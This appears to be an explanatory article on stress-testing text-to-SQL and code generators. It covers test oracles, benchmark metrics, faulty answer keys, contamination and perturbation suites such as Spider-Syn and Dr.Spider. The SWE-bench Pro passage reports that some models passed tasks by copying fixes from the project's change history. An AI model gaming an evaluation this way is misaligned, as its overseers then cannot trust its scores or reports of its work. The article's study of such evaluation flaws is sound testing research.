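# Automated adversarial search for failures in language-model query and code generators

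## What do query and code generators produce, and how is it judged?

Automated adversarial search is a form of software testing in which one program generates test cases to make another program fail. Here, the programs under test are language models that turn a plain-language request into a database query or program code. People who can't program use these generators to get figures from a database, and programmers use them to write functions and fix bugs.

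Many of the failures produce no error message. For example, a query that counts the wrong thing runs normally and returns a plausible number, whereas a misspelt column name stops the query with an error that alerts the user. To find these silent failures, a tester needs test inputs and a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

### The two tasks

A relational database stores information in tables, with a row for each item and a column for each property. SQL is the standard language for retrieving that information, and text-to-SQL is the task of turning a plain-language question into an SQL query. The generator takes the question and the schema, which describes the database's tables and columns, and returns a query. The database software runs the query, and the user sees the result.

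Some systems take a hint as well. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, call the hint "external knowledge evidence" and write the whole task as

$$Y = f(Q, D, K \mid \theta)$$

where $Q$ is the question, $D$ the database with its tables and columns, $K$ the hint, $\theta$ the parameters of the model and $Y$ the query that comes out. The hint supplies what a reader could not guess from the question and the column names. In one of their databases, on professional basketball, a question about players in the position of center needs the hint that these are the rows with `pos = C`.

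Code generation covers a wider range of jobs. In a small job, the model completes a function from its first line, which gives the name and arguments, and a short description of what the function should do. In a large one, it receives a bug report and an entire codebase and returns a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. In either task, the generator under test is called the *target model*.

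### One question, two queries

Suppose that a shop keeps its orders in a single table, `orders(order_id, customer_id, order_date, amount)`, and that the manager wants to know: "How many customers ordered in 2025?" A hint might add that `order_date` holds text in the form YYYY-MM-DD. A person who knows SQL would write:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)
FROM orders
WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31';
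```

The last line keeps only the orders from 2025, and `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)` counts each customer among them once. Now suppose that the generator returns this instead:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM orders
WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31';
```

`COUNT(*)` counts rows, and each row is an order. A customer who ordered five times adds five to the total. The query answers a different question from the manager's, but whether anyone notices depends on the data. Here is a small test database:

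| order_id | customer_id | order_date | amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 2025-02-03 | 40 |
| 2 | 23 | 2025-03-19 | 15 |
| 3 | 31 | 2025-09-02 | 60 |
| 4 | 42 | 2024-11-30 | 25 |

Every customer in it ordered exactly once. Three of the orders are from 2025, so they come from three different customers, and both queries return 3.

Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SPOTIT*, found a similar case in a widely used benchmark. The question was how many male patients with Behcet disease, tested between 1995 and 1997, did not stay in hospital. The human-written query counted a patient once for every matching examination, while the other query counted each patient once. Both returned 2 on the benchmark's own test database. Klopfenstein and colleagues considered both readings defensible, since a hospital might care about its workload or about its number of patients. The shop manager's question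 is not ambiguous in this way.

### Judging a query

Makers of text-to-SQL benchmarks judge generated queries against a *gold query*, a human-written query that they treat as the right answer. In the example, it is the one with `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)`. For their benchmark, Li and colleagues had two annotators independently write a query for each question. They kept the pairs whose results agreed, and experts worked with the annotators towards a consensus on the rest. Experts then picked the gold query.

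Comparing the generated query with the gold query letter by letter would be too strict. A query with `order_date >= '2025-01-01' AND order_date <= '2025-12-31'` means exactly the same as one with `BETWEEN`, and a string comparison would reject it. The usual measure therefore compares results. *Execution accuracy* is the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as the gold query on the benchmark's test database:

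$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(V_n = \hat{V}_n)$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $V_n$ is the result of the gold query for question $n$, $\hat{V}_n$ is the result of the generated query, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two results match and 0 if they do not. In the version that Klopfenstein and colleagues write out, two results match if they contain the same set of rows, regardless of order or repeats. If the manager had wanted the customers listed from newest to oldest, a query that ignored the order would still pass.

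On the four-row database the row-counting query scores a 1. Execution accuracy marks it correct.

Software testers have a general name for whatever decides whether an output is right: a *test oracle*. In the example the oracle is the rule "run both queries on the four rows and compare the numbers". Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define an oracle as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour, and they consider this side of testing much less well solved than the generation of test inputs. They also give two properties by which to judge an oracle. Let $G$ be an ideal oracle that always gives the right verdict, something testers almost never have, and let $D$ be the oracle they actually use. Then $D$ is *sound* if everything it accepts is truly correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is truly correct:

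$$\text{sound: } D(a) \Rightarrow G(a) \qquad\qquad \text{complete: } G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$$

Execution accuracy is not sound, because a wrong query can pass, as the row count shows. It is nearly complete when the gold query is right, because a query with the same meaning returns the same result on any database. If the gold query is wrong, a correct answer can count as a failure.

### Judging a program

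For program code, the usual oracle is a set of unit tests, each of which runs the code on a chosen input and checks the output. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argue for this over comparison with a reference solution on the ground that a huge variety of programs can do the same job. The shop manager's question could just as well lead to a Python function:

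```python
def customers_in_2025(orders):
    return len([o for o in orders
                if o["order_date"].startswith("2025")])
```

It contains the same mistake as the second query, but it passes a unit test that uses the four rows above as input and expects 3.

Language models choose their output partly at random, so the same request can yield a right program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The standard measure takes this into account. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ generated programs passes all of a task's tests. A tester could generate exactly $k$ programs per task and see whether any of them passes, but that estimate swings widely from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number $n$, count the $c$ programs that pass, and compute

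$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ programs, drawn at random without replacement from the $n$, all come from the $n-c$ failures. One minus that is the probability that at least one passes, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the tasks. If 3 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is $1 - 21/252$, or about 0.92. The more obvious formula for pass@5, $1-(1-0.3)^5$, gives 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that this estimator is biased; for any $k$ above 1, it is too low on average. They used 200 programs per task in their experiments.

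A high pass@k for a large $k$ is easy to misread. As Chen and colleagues point out, it measures success when someone can use the tests to pick the best of $k$ programs. The user of an autocomplete tool has no tests and sees one suggestion, so pass@1 is closer to that user's experience. For any $k$, the measure misses the errors that the tests miss. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) also stresses this dependence on the tests.

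### Four benchmarks

Four collections of tasks come up again and again in this field, two for queries and two for code.

*Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the older of the two text-to-SQL benchmarks, contains 10,181 questions and 5,693 queries that eleven students wrote for 200 databases from 138 domains. Its training and test sets use different databases, so models are tested on schemas they have not seen. BIRD (Li and colleagues) has 12,751 question–query pairs on 95 databases totalling 33.4 gigabytes. Unlike Spider, it provides hints, and its databases contain many messy real-world values.

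Chen and colleagues released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, with their paper. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description, and there are on average 7.7 unit tests per problem. One problem is to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is closer to a programmer's daily work. It contains 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, each with the developers' own fix. The model gets the report and the codebase and has to produce a patch. The patch must pass the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, along with tests that check that it hasn't broken anything that worked before. An attempt fails if any test fails, so a partial fix counts the same as no fix, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving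 Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains. Later versions include SWE-bench Verified, which has more reliable tasks, and, according to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), versions for Java and other languages.

### Searching over requests

A benchmark tests the generator on one wording of each question. A search over requests varies the wording or the schema description to see whether the generator fails when the same question is presented differently. These failures are distinct from security exploits such as SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a query, although some researchers in this field call the failures "vulnerabilities".

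The basic step in the search is the *perturbation*, a change to the request or the schema description that is meant to leave the right answer unchanged. "In 2025, how many customers placed an order?" is a perturbation of the manager's question. "How many orders did customers place in 2025?" uses nearly the same words, but its right answer is the number of rows, so it doesn't qualify. An automated search has to exclude changes like this one, or it will report failures where the generator was right.

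Wang, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Rules*, start only from questions that the target model already answers correctly. Write $M$ for the target model, $q'$ and $s'$ for the perturbed question and schema, and $y^*$ for the correct result. A valid perturbation exposes a failure if

$$\mathrm{Exec}(M(q', s')) \neq y^*$$

where $\mathrm{Exec}$ runs the query on the database. Because the model got the original right, they reason, a failure on the perturbed version points to fragility rather than to a lack of ability.

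It matters a great deal whether the perturbations come from a fixed suite or an adaptive search. A *fixed suite* is a set of test cases or rules written in advance that stays the same whatever the target model does. *MT-Teql* (Ma and Wang, 2020), for example, uses twelve rules, four for questions and eight for schemas. One would turn the manager's question into "Tell me how many customers ordered in 2025", and another would shuffle the columns of `orders`. In an *adaptive search*, each new test depends on earlier outcomes. If the generator starts to count rows when `customer_id` is renamed `client_no`, the search tries other obscure names for that column. If the new name causes no failure, the search might try wording the date more vaguely instead.

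All of this still needs an oracle, and nobody has written a gold query for most real questions. Testers can instead use a *metamorphic relation*, a rule for how outputs must relate when the input changes in a known way. Ma and Wang illustrate it with the sine function. Since $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$, a tester can check a sine routine on any number without knowing the true value. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes the procedure as deriving a follow-up input from a source input and checking the pair of outputs. For the manager's question, one such rule is that two wordings must give the same number.

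The two outputs need not be equal. *Input Relation Prompting for Metamorphic Testing on Query-Based Systems* (2026) uses the example of a search engine, where every result for "all universities in Taiwan" should also appear under "all universities in Asia". By the same logic, the customers who ordered in March 2025 cannot outnumber those who ordered in all of 2025.

These relations check consistency, which is weaker than correctness. A generator that counts rows for every question passes both checks even when a count is the wrong answer, because it gives the same number for both wordings and its figure for March never exceeds its figure for the year.

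### Searching over data

A tester can expose that generator's error by keeping the request the same and changing the data. Suppose the tester adds one row to the test database, a second order by customer 17 in June 2025. The number of customers is still 3, but the row-counting query now returns 4. A search over databases or program inputs works the same way. It takes an output that the benchmark marked correct and looks for an input on which that output gives the wrong result.

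A query stands to a database as a function stands to its arguments, so a single test database amounts to a single test input. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, make the standard explicit. Two queries $q_1$ and $q_2$ are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database $w$:

$$\forall w: \; [\![q_1]\!]_w = [\![q_2]\!]_w$$

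No algorithm can decide, for every pair of queries, whether the two return the same results on every database. But a search can look for one database on which they differ. If it finds one, the generated query is wrong, provided that the gold query is right. For code, the search is for more test inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) applies this approach to HumanEval, expanding its handful of manual tests per problem about eightyfold. For the Python function above, one extra test with a repeat customer would expose the error.

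A search over requests can miss failures if the test database lacks the data to expose them. Suppose the target model answers the manager's original question with `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)` and the reworded one with `COUNT(*)`. The search is meant to find this kind of failure, but both queries return 3 on the four-row database, so it records the failure only when the fifth row is added.

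## Why do strong benchmark scores not carry over to deployment?

In *Argo-Bench*, Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) gave 14 current models 210 data tasks in a simulated company, and the best model solved 34.8% of them. By comparison, on 24 September 2026 the best system on the BIRD leaderboard scored 82.4%, against 93.0% for people, and the best on Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider, scored 96.7%. The paper cites these figures as a reason someone might think the problem is nearly solved.

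Part of this gap arises because companies have larger and stranger databases than most benchmarks do, and their employees ask vaguer questions. The rest comes from errors in the scores. Wrong answer keys mostly lower scores, while models that saw the answers in training score too high.

### Larger databases and unwritten definitions

XLANG Lab released *Spider 2.0* in 2024 as a harder test than the original Spider. Its 632 problems use databases from real applications, often with more than 1,000 columns, and a correct solution can take over 100 lines of SQL. GPT-4o, which scored 86.6% on the original, solved 10.1% of the new problems. OpenAI's more advanced o1-preview solved 17.1%.

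In *Spider 2.0*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2024) attribute 35.5% of the errors to faulty data analysis. In one case, the model sorted the results by number of users when the question asked for the retention ratio. In another 27.6% of the errors, the model used the wrong tables or columns, which is easy to do when a database has over 755 columns on average, compared with about 54 in BIRD. Many of the databases also lack foreign keys, which declare that a column in one table refers to rows in another, so the model has to work out how the tables fit together.

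These figures are out of date. On Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions that all run on the Snowflake database service, the best score rose from 23.8% at release to 90.3%, and then to 96.7% in September 2026. Much of the rise came from better *agents*, programs in which a language model runs queries and reads the results before it answers. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the model, XLANG Lab's own basic agent scored 25.8%, while an agent from the company Meituan scored 61.4%. A business that connects the same model to its database through a simple setup shouldn't expect the higher score.

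Tomitsuka and colleagues also doubt that Spider 2.0-Snow resembles a company's data. Two thirds of its questions use public datasets whose schemas appear in tutorials and textbooks, so a model may have seen them in training. A sale usually fits in one table in these datasets, but in a company's accounting system it can involve ten or more tables that all have to be consistent.

TextQL, a vendor of data agents, built a benchmark that simulates a food delivery platform in New York City, with 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. The tasks include forecasting costs and banning fraudulent accounts, so the 34.8% is not a text-to-SQL score. A model solves a task only if it gets at least 95 of 100 points, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 59.5. TextQL has an interest in showing that the problem is still hard. However, the simulation is easier than reality in one respect, because no two tables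 contradict each other. The consultants who helped design it called this the biggest difference from their customers' systems.

For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) interviewed Hasura's customers in six industries about the questions they ask of their data. Hasura sells a data agent and employs some of the researchers. The customers' questions often relied on private definitions. A "power user", for example, might be someone in the top fifth for use of the product's features who also manages several projects and logs in frequently. A model could not find that definition in the schema. The data also sat in several systems that identified the same customer in different ways.

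Ma and colleagues recreated some of these conditions in the Data Agent Benchmark. They took public datasets, spread each over at least two database systems and made the identifiers inconsistent, so that item 123 became `bid_123` in one table and `bref_123` in another. They also moved some values from their columns into free text. The first version had 54 questions on 12 datasets, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, failed on 62% of attempts. The current version has 104 questions on 17 datasets, and GPT-5.5 leads with a pass@1 of 57% and a pass@5 of 70%. On the 54 cheapest questions, where all models used the same agent software, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60%. Stronger models have since come out, so these figures are probably a little low.

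Missing documentation explains less of the difficulty than one might expect. When Ma and colleagues withheld both the database descriptions and the hints about data quality, accuracy fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points. The agents looked up the schemas themselves. But no query can recover a missing business definition, such as what a company means by "power user".

Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the agents' wrong answers into types that they had defined. It attributed 57% to faulty implementation, 31% to a faulty plan and only 11% to the wrong data source. These labels are rough. A human reviewer fully agreed with 20 of 30, and a second model attributed about as many errors to planning as to implementation. But both models chose the wrong data source much less often than either of the other two. Compared with the 27.6% from 2024, this lower share suggests that models have become better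 at finding the right columns and now fail mainly at deciding what to compute and computing it, though the two benchmarks differ too much for us to be sure.

### Questions with more than one reading

Suppose the shop manager asks for "our best customers in 2025". The manager could mean the customers who spent the most or the ones who ordered most often, and hasn't said how many to list. A benchmark's gold query is based on one reading. A generator that uses another gets no credit, even if that reading is just as sensible, so ambiguity lowers benchmark scores. In deployment, the generator returns a list based on one reading, and the manager may never find out which one.

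Ambiguity is common even in benchmarks, whose makers try to avoid it. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports ambiguity in 78 of 498 questions from BIRD and 18 of 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow, about 15% of each. One BIRD question asks for the driver with the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database contains many races of that name, and the question doesn't specify a year or whether to return the driver's name or number.

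Some benchmark failures would hardly matter to users. For seven Spider 2.0-Snow questions, the evaluation software accepts an answer only if the query removes quotation marks from the text, even though the question doesn't include this requirement.

Some real questions are too open-ended for any benchmark of this type. Hasura's customers ask questions such as "What should I do to improve my support process?", but Ma and colleagues left these out because they have no single right answer. Separately, generators can change their answer when someone merely rewords a clear question.

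### Wrong queries that run without error

Counting orders instead of customers was one silent error. Another common one is a join that duplicates rows. Suppose that the shop sends some orders in several parcels and keeps track of them in a second table, `parcels(parcel_id, order_id)`. The manager asks: "What is the total value of the 2025 orders that we have shipped?" Of the three orders from 2025, order 1 (worth 40) went out in one parcel, order 3 (worth 60) went out in two, and order 2 is still in the shop. The right answer is 100. The generator returns:

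```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN parcels AS p ON o.order_id = p.order_id
WHERE o.order_date BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31';
```

A join pairs each row of one table with every matching row of the other. Before it adds anything up, the database software therefore has these rows:

| order_id | amount | parcel_id |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 501 |
| 3 | 60 | 502 |
| 3 | 60 | 503 |

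The sum is 160, and again there is no error message. `SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)` may look like a repair, and it does return 100 here. But it would also count two different orders as one if they happened to cost the same. A correct query uses the second table only to check whether an order has shipped:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31'
  AND order_id IN (SELECT order_id FROM parcels);
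```

People make this mistake too. Jin and colleagues found four gold queries in Spider 2.0-Snow in which a join or similar operation multiplied the rows and the annotators didn't remove the duplicates.

Ma and colleagues give other examples of silent errors. An agent that searched patient records for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE" and recorded the wrong gender. Another agent, asked for the average rating of books from a certain decade, averaged the books' average ratings instead of the individual reviews. If one book has a single review of 5 and another has 99 reviews of 3, the agent's method gives 4.0, but the average of all 100 reviews is 3.02.

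There is little first-hand evidence on how often this happens in deployment. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, describes one case in which a user asked a data agent for the 30-day readmission rate of "MA members" with heart failure. MA stands for Medicare Advantage, one of two alternative forms of the US health insurance programme Medicare. The agent drew on two systems that named the plans differently. It reduced both to the shared label "Medicare" and wrote a query with the filter `plan_type = 'Medicare'`, which also included members of the other form. The query ran without error, and the user accepted the result. A clinical reviewer noticed the mistake days later.

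Thoughtworks doesn't name the client or say what the wrong figure was, and it advises companies on this sort of problem, so the story is at best an illustration of why the usual safeguards fail. The query passed every check on syntax, data types and the form of the result, because the error was in the meaning it gave to "MA members".

The other public information is about usage. Ma and colleagues note that Uber's query generator handles over 1.2 million queries a month and that thousands of OpenAI's employees use an internal data agent, but give no figures on how many answers are right.

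### Wrong answer keys

Jin and colleagues carried out the most thorough audit of text-to-SQL answer keys so far. They examined the 498 distinct items in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD's development set, and the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow items whose gold queries were public.

First, an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model examined each item by running test queries on the database and reported anything that looked wrong. Two of the four researchers then independently checked every flagged item, and all four discussed the cases where the two disagreed. They confirmed errors in 228 of the 274 flagged items in BIRD and 70 of the 79 in Spider 2.0-Snow. Finally, they searched for similar errors in other items from the same databases and, for BIRD, added errors from an earlier audit by the company Arcwise.

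In the end they had 263 faulty items in BIRD Mini-Dev, or 52.8%, and 76 in Spider 2.0-Snow, or 62.8%. Some items had several faults:

| Type of fault | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold query doesn't match the question | 77 | 37 | The question asks for values strictly between two limits, and the query includes the limits |
| Annotator misunderstood the data or schema | 152 | 44 | An event has several budget entries, and the query doesn't add them up |
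| Wrong domain knowledge | 28 | 9 | The query ignores racing drivers who finished a lap behind the leader |
| Ambiguous question | 78 | 18 | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to either of two columns |

These percentages include more than the gold queries that return a wrong result. Jin and colleagues also count an item as faulty if the question is ambiguous, even when the gold query is a fair reading of it. But they didn't check every item the agent had passed, so they may have missed some faults.

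Other estimates are lower. Arcwise had found 161 faulty items in BIRD Mini-Dev, or 32.3%. In *MCI-SQL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) corrected 412 of the 1,534 items in BIRD's full development set, or 27%. The estimates depend on what counts as a fault, but all exceed a quarter of the items.

Jin and colleagues tested how the faults affect scores. They drew 100 random items from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that needed it, rewriting 41 gold queries, 19 questions and 17 hints. For six items they also changed the data, because incorrect queries had been returning the right result. They then ran 16 open-source agents on the original and corrected versions.

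Twelve agents scored higher on the corrected items and four scored lower, with relative changes from −7% to +31%. On average, an agent gained credit on 16.4 items and lost it on 8.0. The agent CHESS rose from 62% to 81%. In twelve of the items where it gained credit, only the gold query had changed, and in five of those the annotators had left out `DISTINCT` when counting. This is the mistake from the shop example, made here by the annotators rather than by CHESS. SFT CodeS-15B, a model trained specifically for text-to-SQL, fell from 56% to 52%. On two items it had left out `DISTINCT` just as the annotators had, so it had received credit under the old key.

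Incorrect gold queries lower the scores of most systems but raise those of systems that make the same mistakes as the annotators. *MCS-SQL* (2024) gives evidence of the lower scores. In a sample of its system's apparent failures, it attributes 62% on BIRD and 73% on Spider to inaccurate gold queries and similar faults in the benchmark.

The corrections also changed the order of the agents. CHESS rose from seventh place to a tie for first, the previous leader fell to seventh, and agents moved by up to nine places in either direction. Jin and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.85 between rankings on the 100 original items and on the full development set, so the sample was representative, but only 0.32 between rankings on the original and corrected items.

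That last number is tentative. With only 16 agents, a 95% confidence interval around 0.32 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7. With 100 items, each item is worth one percentage point, so agents with similar scores easily swap ranks. The agents also received clearer questions and hints, so some did better because the task was easier to understand. The researchers revised each item until they and their o3-based agent agreed, for up to three rounds, which may have favoured systems that reason like o3. The finding that a quarter or more of the items are faulty is much better supported than the new ranking.

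The figure for Spider 2.0-Snow is out of date, because Jin and colleagues used the 20 August version and its makers updated the gold queries on 29 October 2025. The update may have fixed many of the faults, which would help explain how a system can now score 96.7%. But XLANG Lab has also published the expected results for all the questions since December 2024 so that developers can test their systems. A developer can adjust a system until it reproduces those results, including the wrong ones. The lab has asked developers not to train models on the gold queries, but it can't easily check whether they comply.

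### Flawed tests and leaked fixes

Unit tests for code have the same problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench in 2024, after three software engineers had reviewed each candidate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives the results of a second review, in which at least six engineers looked at each of the 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

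Of the benchmark problems examined, 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the problem description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any fix that gave this function another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. In one case, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three bugs together, and the benchmark described only one but tested for all three.

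The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 found hard, which were the only ones OpenAI audited. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Flaws like these cause correct patches to be rejected, which makes models look worse than they are.

OpenAI also found that *contamination*, meaning that a model has seen test problems and their fixes in training, inflates models' scores. The problems come from public projects, and models learn from public code, so a model may have seen them before. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem over up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced original fixes or exact details of problem descriptions. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification code.

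Contamination matters most where the tests are too strict. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. An equally capable model that had not been trained on the fix would probably have failed the same test.

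OpenAI may gain from retiring the benchmark because, as the news site The Decoder noted, contamination can make competitors look better, especially those with open models. But OpenAI published transcripts of several examples, and it found contamination in its own model too.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI audited that benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final decisions, which classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.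 A writer quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had separately audited the whole set and considered 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

Most of these faults again cause correct solutions to fail. Others let incomplete solutions pass because the tests check too little. The engineers saw such lax tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents did in 4.1%.

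The pass rate shows that broken tasks don't always count against a model. If all the broken tasks (27.4%) had been impossible, no model could have scored above 72.6%, yet the best reached 80.3%. Some models may have passed because of weak tests, and some may have remembered the fix, although OpenAI found less contamination here than in SWE-bench Verified. Some models also copied the solution from the project's record of past changes, and the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A model can't do this when a programmer gives it a new bug, because no finished fix exists to copy.

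## What do fixed robustness suites test, and what have they found?

A generator can score well on a benchmark even if it depends on the exact wording of the questions and schemas. From 2020 on, researchers tested for this dependence with fixed suites of reworded benchmark questions or altered schemas.

The people who wrote Spider's questions could see the schema, and most of their questions repeat the names of the tables and columns that the query needs. A model can therefore answer many of them by matching words. Researchers suspected that relying on this would be a weakness in a company, where most people who ask questions have never seen the schema and use their own words.

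### Synonyms and renamed columns

Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution*, replaced words in Spider's questions that matched table and column names, and occasionally stored values, with common synonyms. The shop manager's question might become "How many buyers ordered in 2025?" Four graduate students in computer science chose the synonyms separately for each subject area, since "flight code" can replace "flight number" but "code" and "number" usually mean different things. The students then checked each other's substitutions, and native English speakers checked them again.

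The result, Spider-Syn, has 7,000 training questions and 1,034 development questions. The best of four models, RAT-SQL with the language model BERT, scored 69.7% on the original development questions and 48.2% on their Spider-Syn versions. These scores come from comparing the parts of each query with those of the gold query, not from comparing query results. The students left 161 of the development questions unchanged, so the whole drop comes from the other 873, on which accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points.

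Gan and colleagues guarantee only that the gold query stays the same, not that the question keeps its meaning. In one question, "dog pets" became "puppy pets", but the gold query still selects all dogs. To save time, the reviewers worked from lists of substitutions without the questions, so they could have missed a synonym that didn't fit its sentence.

*Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models Against Natural and Realistic Adversarial Table Perturbation* (Pi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changed the tables but not the questions. For its suite, ADVETA, five trained annotators renamed or added columns in 3,124 tables from three datasets, and a second annotator reviewed each change. A new name had to mean the same as the old one and sound natural in its table. A student's "height", for example, could become "tallness" but not "altitude". An added column and an existing one had to be close in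 meaning but not interchangeable, like profits and sales.

Suppose that a tester adds the column `payment_date` to the shop's table:

| order_id | customer_id | order_date | payment_date | amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 2025-02-03 | 2025-02-03 | 40 |
| 2 | 23 | 2025-03-19 | 2025-03-21 | 15 |
| 3 | 31 | 2025-09-02 | 2025-09-02 | 60 |
| 4 | 42 | 2024-11-30 | 2025-01-04 | 25 |

The manager again asks how many customers ordered in 2025. The gold query doesn't change, and the right answer is still 3. But a generator now has two dates to choose from and might return this:

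```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)
FROM orders
WHERE payment_date BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31';
```

Customer 42 ordered in 2024 and paid in 2025, so the result is 4. If the tester had called the new column `purchase_date`, the test would be unfair because the question could refer to either column.

Renaming columns lowered scores more than adding them. The model DuoRAT scored 69.9% on the original Spider tables, 36.4% with added columns and 23.8% with renamed ones. Across nine model-dataset pairs, models lost an average of 25.6% of their original score when columns were added and 53.1% when columns were renamed.

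### Seventeen kinds of change

*Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers a much wider range of changes, with 17 test sets and about 15,000 pairs of original and changed cases. Three sets change the database, nine reword the question, and five change the question and the gold query together.

The researchers changed the databases using dictionaries of synonyms and abbreviations, and their own ideas for storing the same information differently. To reword the questions, they first had crowdworkers paraphrase 100 Spider questions five times each without seeing the schema. Only 270 of the 500 paraphrases kept the original meaning. The researchers sorted these into nine types and had the language model OPT write more of each type. Three people who knew SQL then reviewed the output that passed an automatic filter and accepted 63% of it.

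Some faulty paraphrases probably got through. Most questions had only one reviewer, and on the 5% that all three reviewers saw, their agreement was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

PICARD, then the leading model on Spider, was also the most robust of those tested. Its execution accuracy fell from 76.6% to 65.9%, averaged over the 17 sets, but the sets differed widely. The table gives six of them, with examples adapted to the shop:

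| Change | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data in different columns | `order_date` becomes `order_year`, `order_month` and `order_day` | 88.7% | 43.7% |
| Column name abbreviated | `customer_id` becomes `cust_id` | 74.9% | 64.7% |
| Column implied but not named | "List the IDs of customers who ordered in 2025" becomes "Who ordered in 2025?" | 86.9% | 64.9% |
| Value written differently | "at least 10 orders" becomes "at least ten orders" | 72.5% | 53.0% |
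| Number changed | "the 3 largest orders" becomes "the 8 largest orders" | 83.2% | 77.1% |
| Other rewording | "How many customers ordered in 2025?" becomes "In 2025, how many customers ordered?" | 79.6% | 78.3% |

PICARD handled rewording well as long as the words for columns and values stayed the same. It failed much more often when those words no longer matched the database, which supports the suspicion that models relied on matching words in the question to words in the database. Changing a number in the question exposed another error, although this isn't a perturbation in the usual sense because it also changes the right answer. PICARD correctly answered a question about the "3 youngest winners" of tennis matches, but when the 3 was changed to an 8, it looked for winners aged 8.

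The fall in accuracy after a perturbation can understate how many correct answers a model loses, because newly correct answers offset some of the losses. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then loses 20 of them after a perturbation and gains 10 others. Its accuracy falls by only 10 points, although a quarter of its right answers have turned wrong. Chang and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness accuracy*, the share of initially correct answers that stay correct, which is 75% in this example.

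### Tests without an answer key

Ma and Wang compared each model's output before and after a change to its input, instead of checking it against a gold query. This let them generate 62,430 tests from Spider's 1,034 development questions using twelve rules. On average, the five models they tested changed their query in only 2.9% of the tests.

That figure is low largely because three quarters of the tests change the schema, mostly in parts that the query doesn't need. Replacing words such as "sum" or "maximum" with synonyms changed the query in 23.3% of cases, but these tests make up just 1% of the total. Some of the schema rules still need a gold query to determine which columns are irrelevant.

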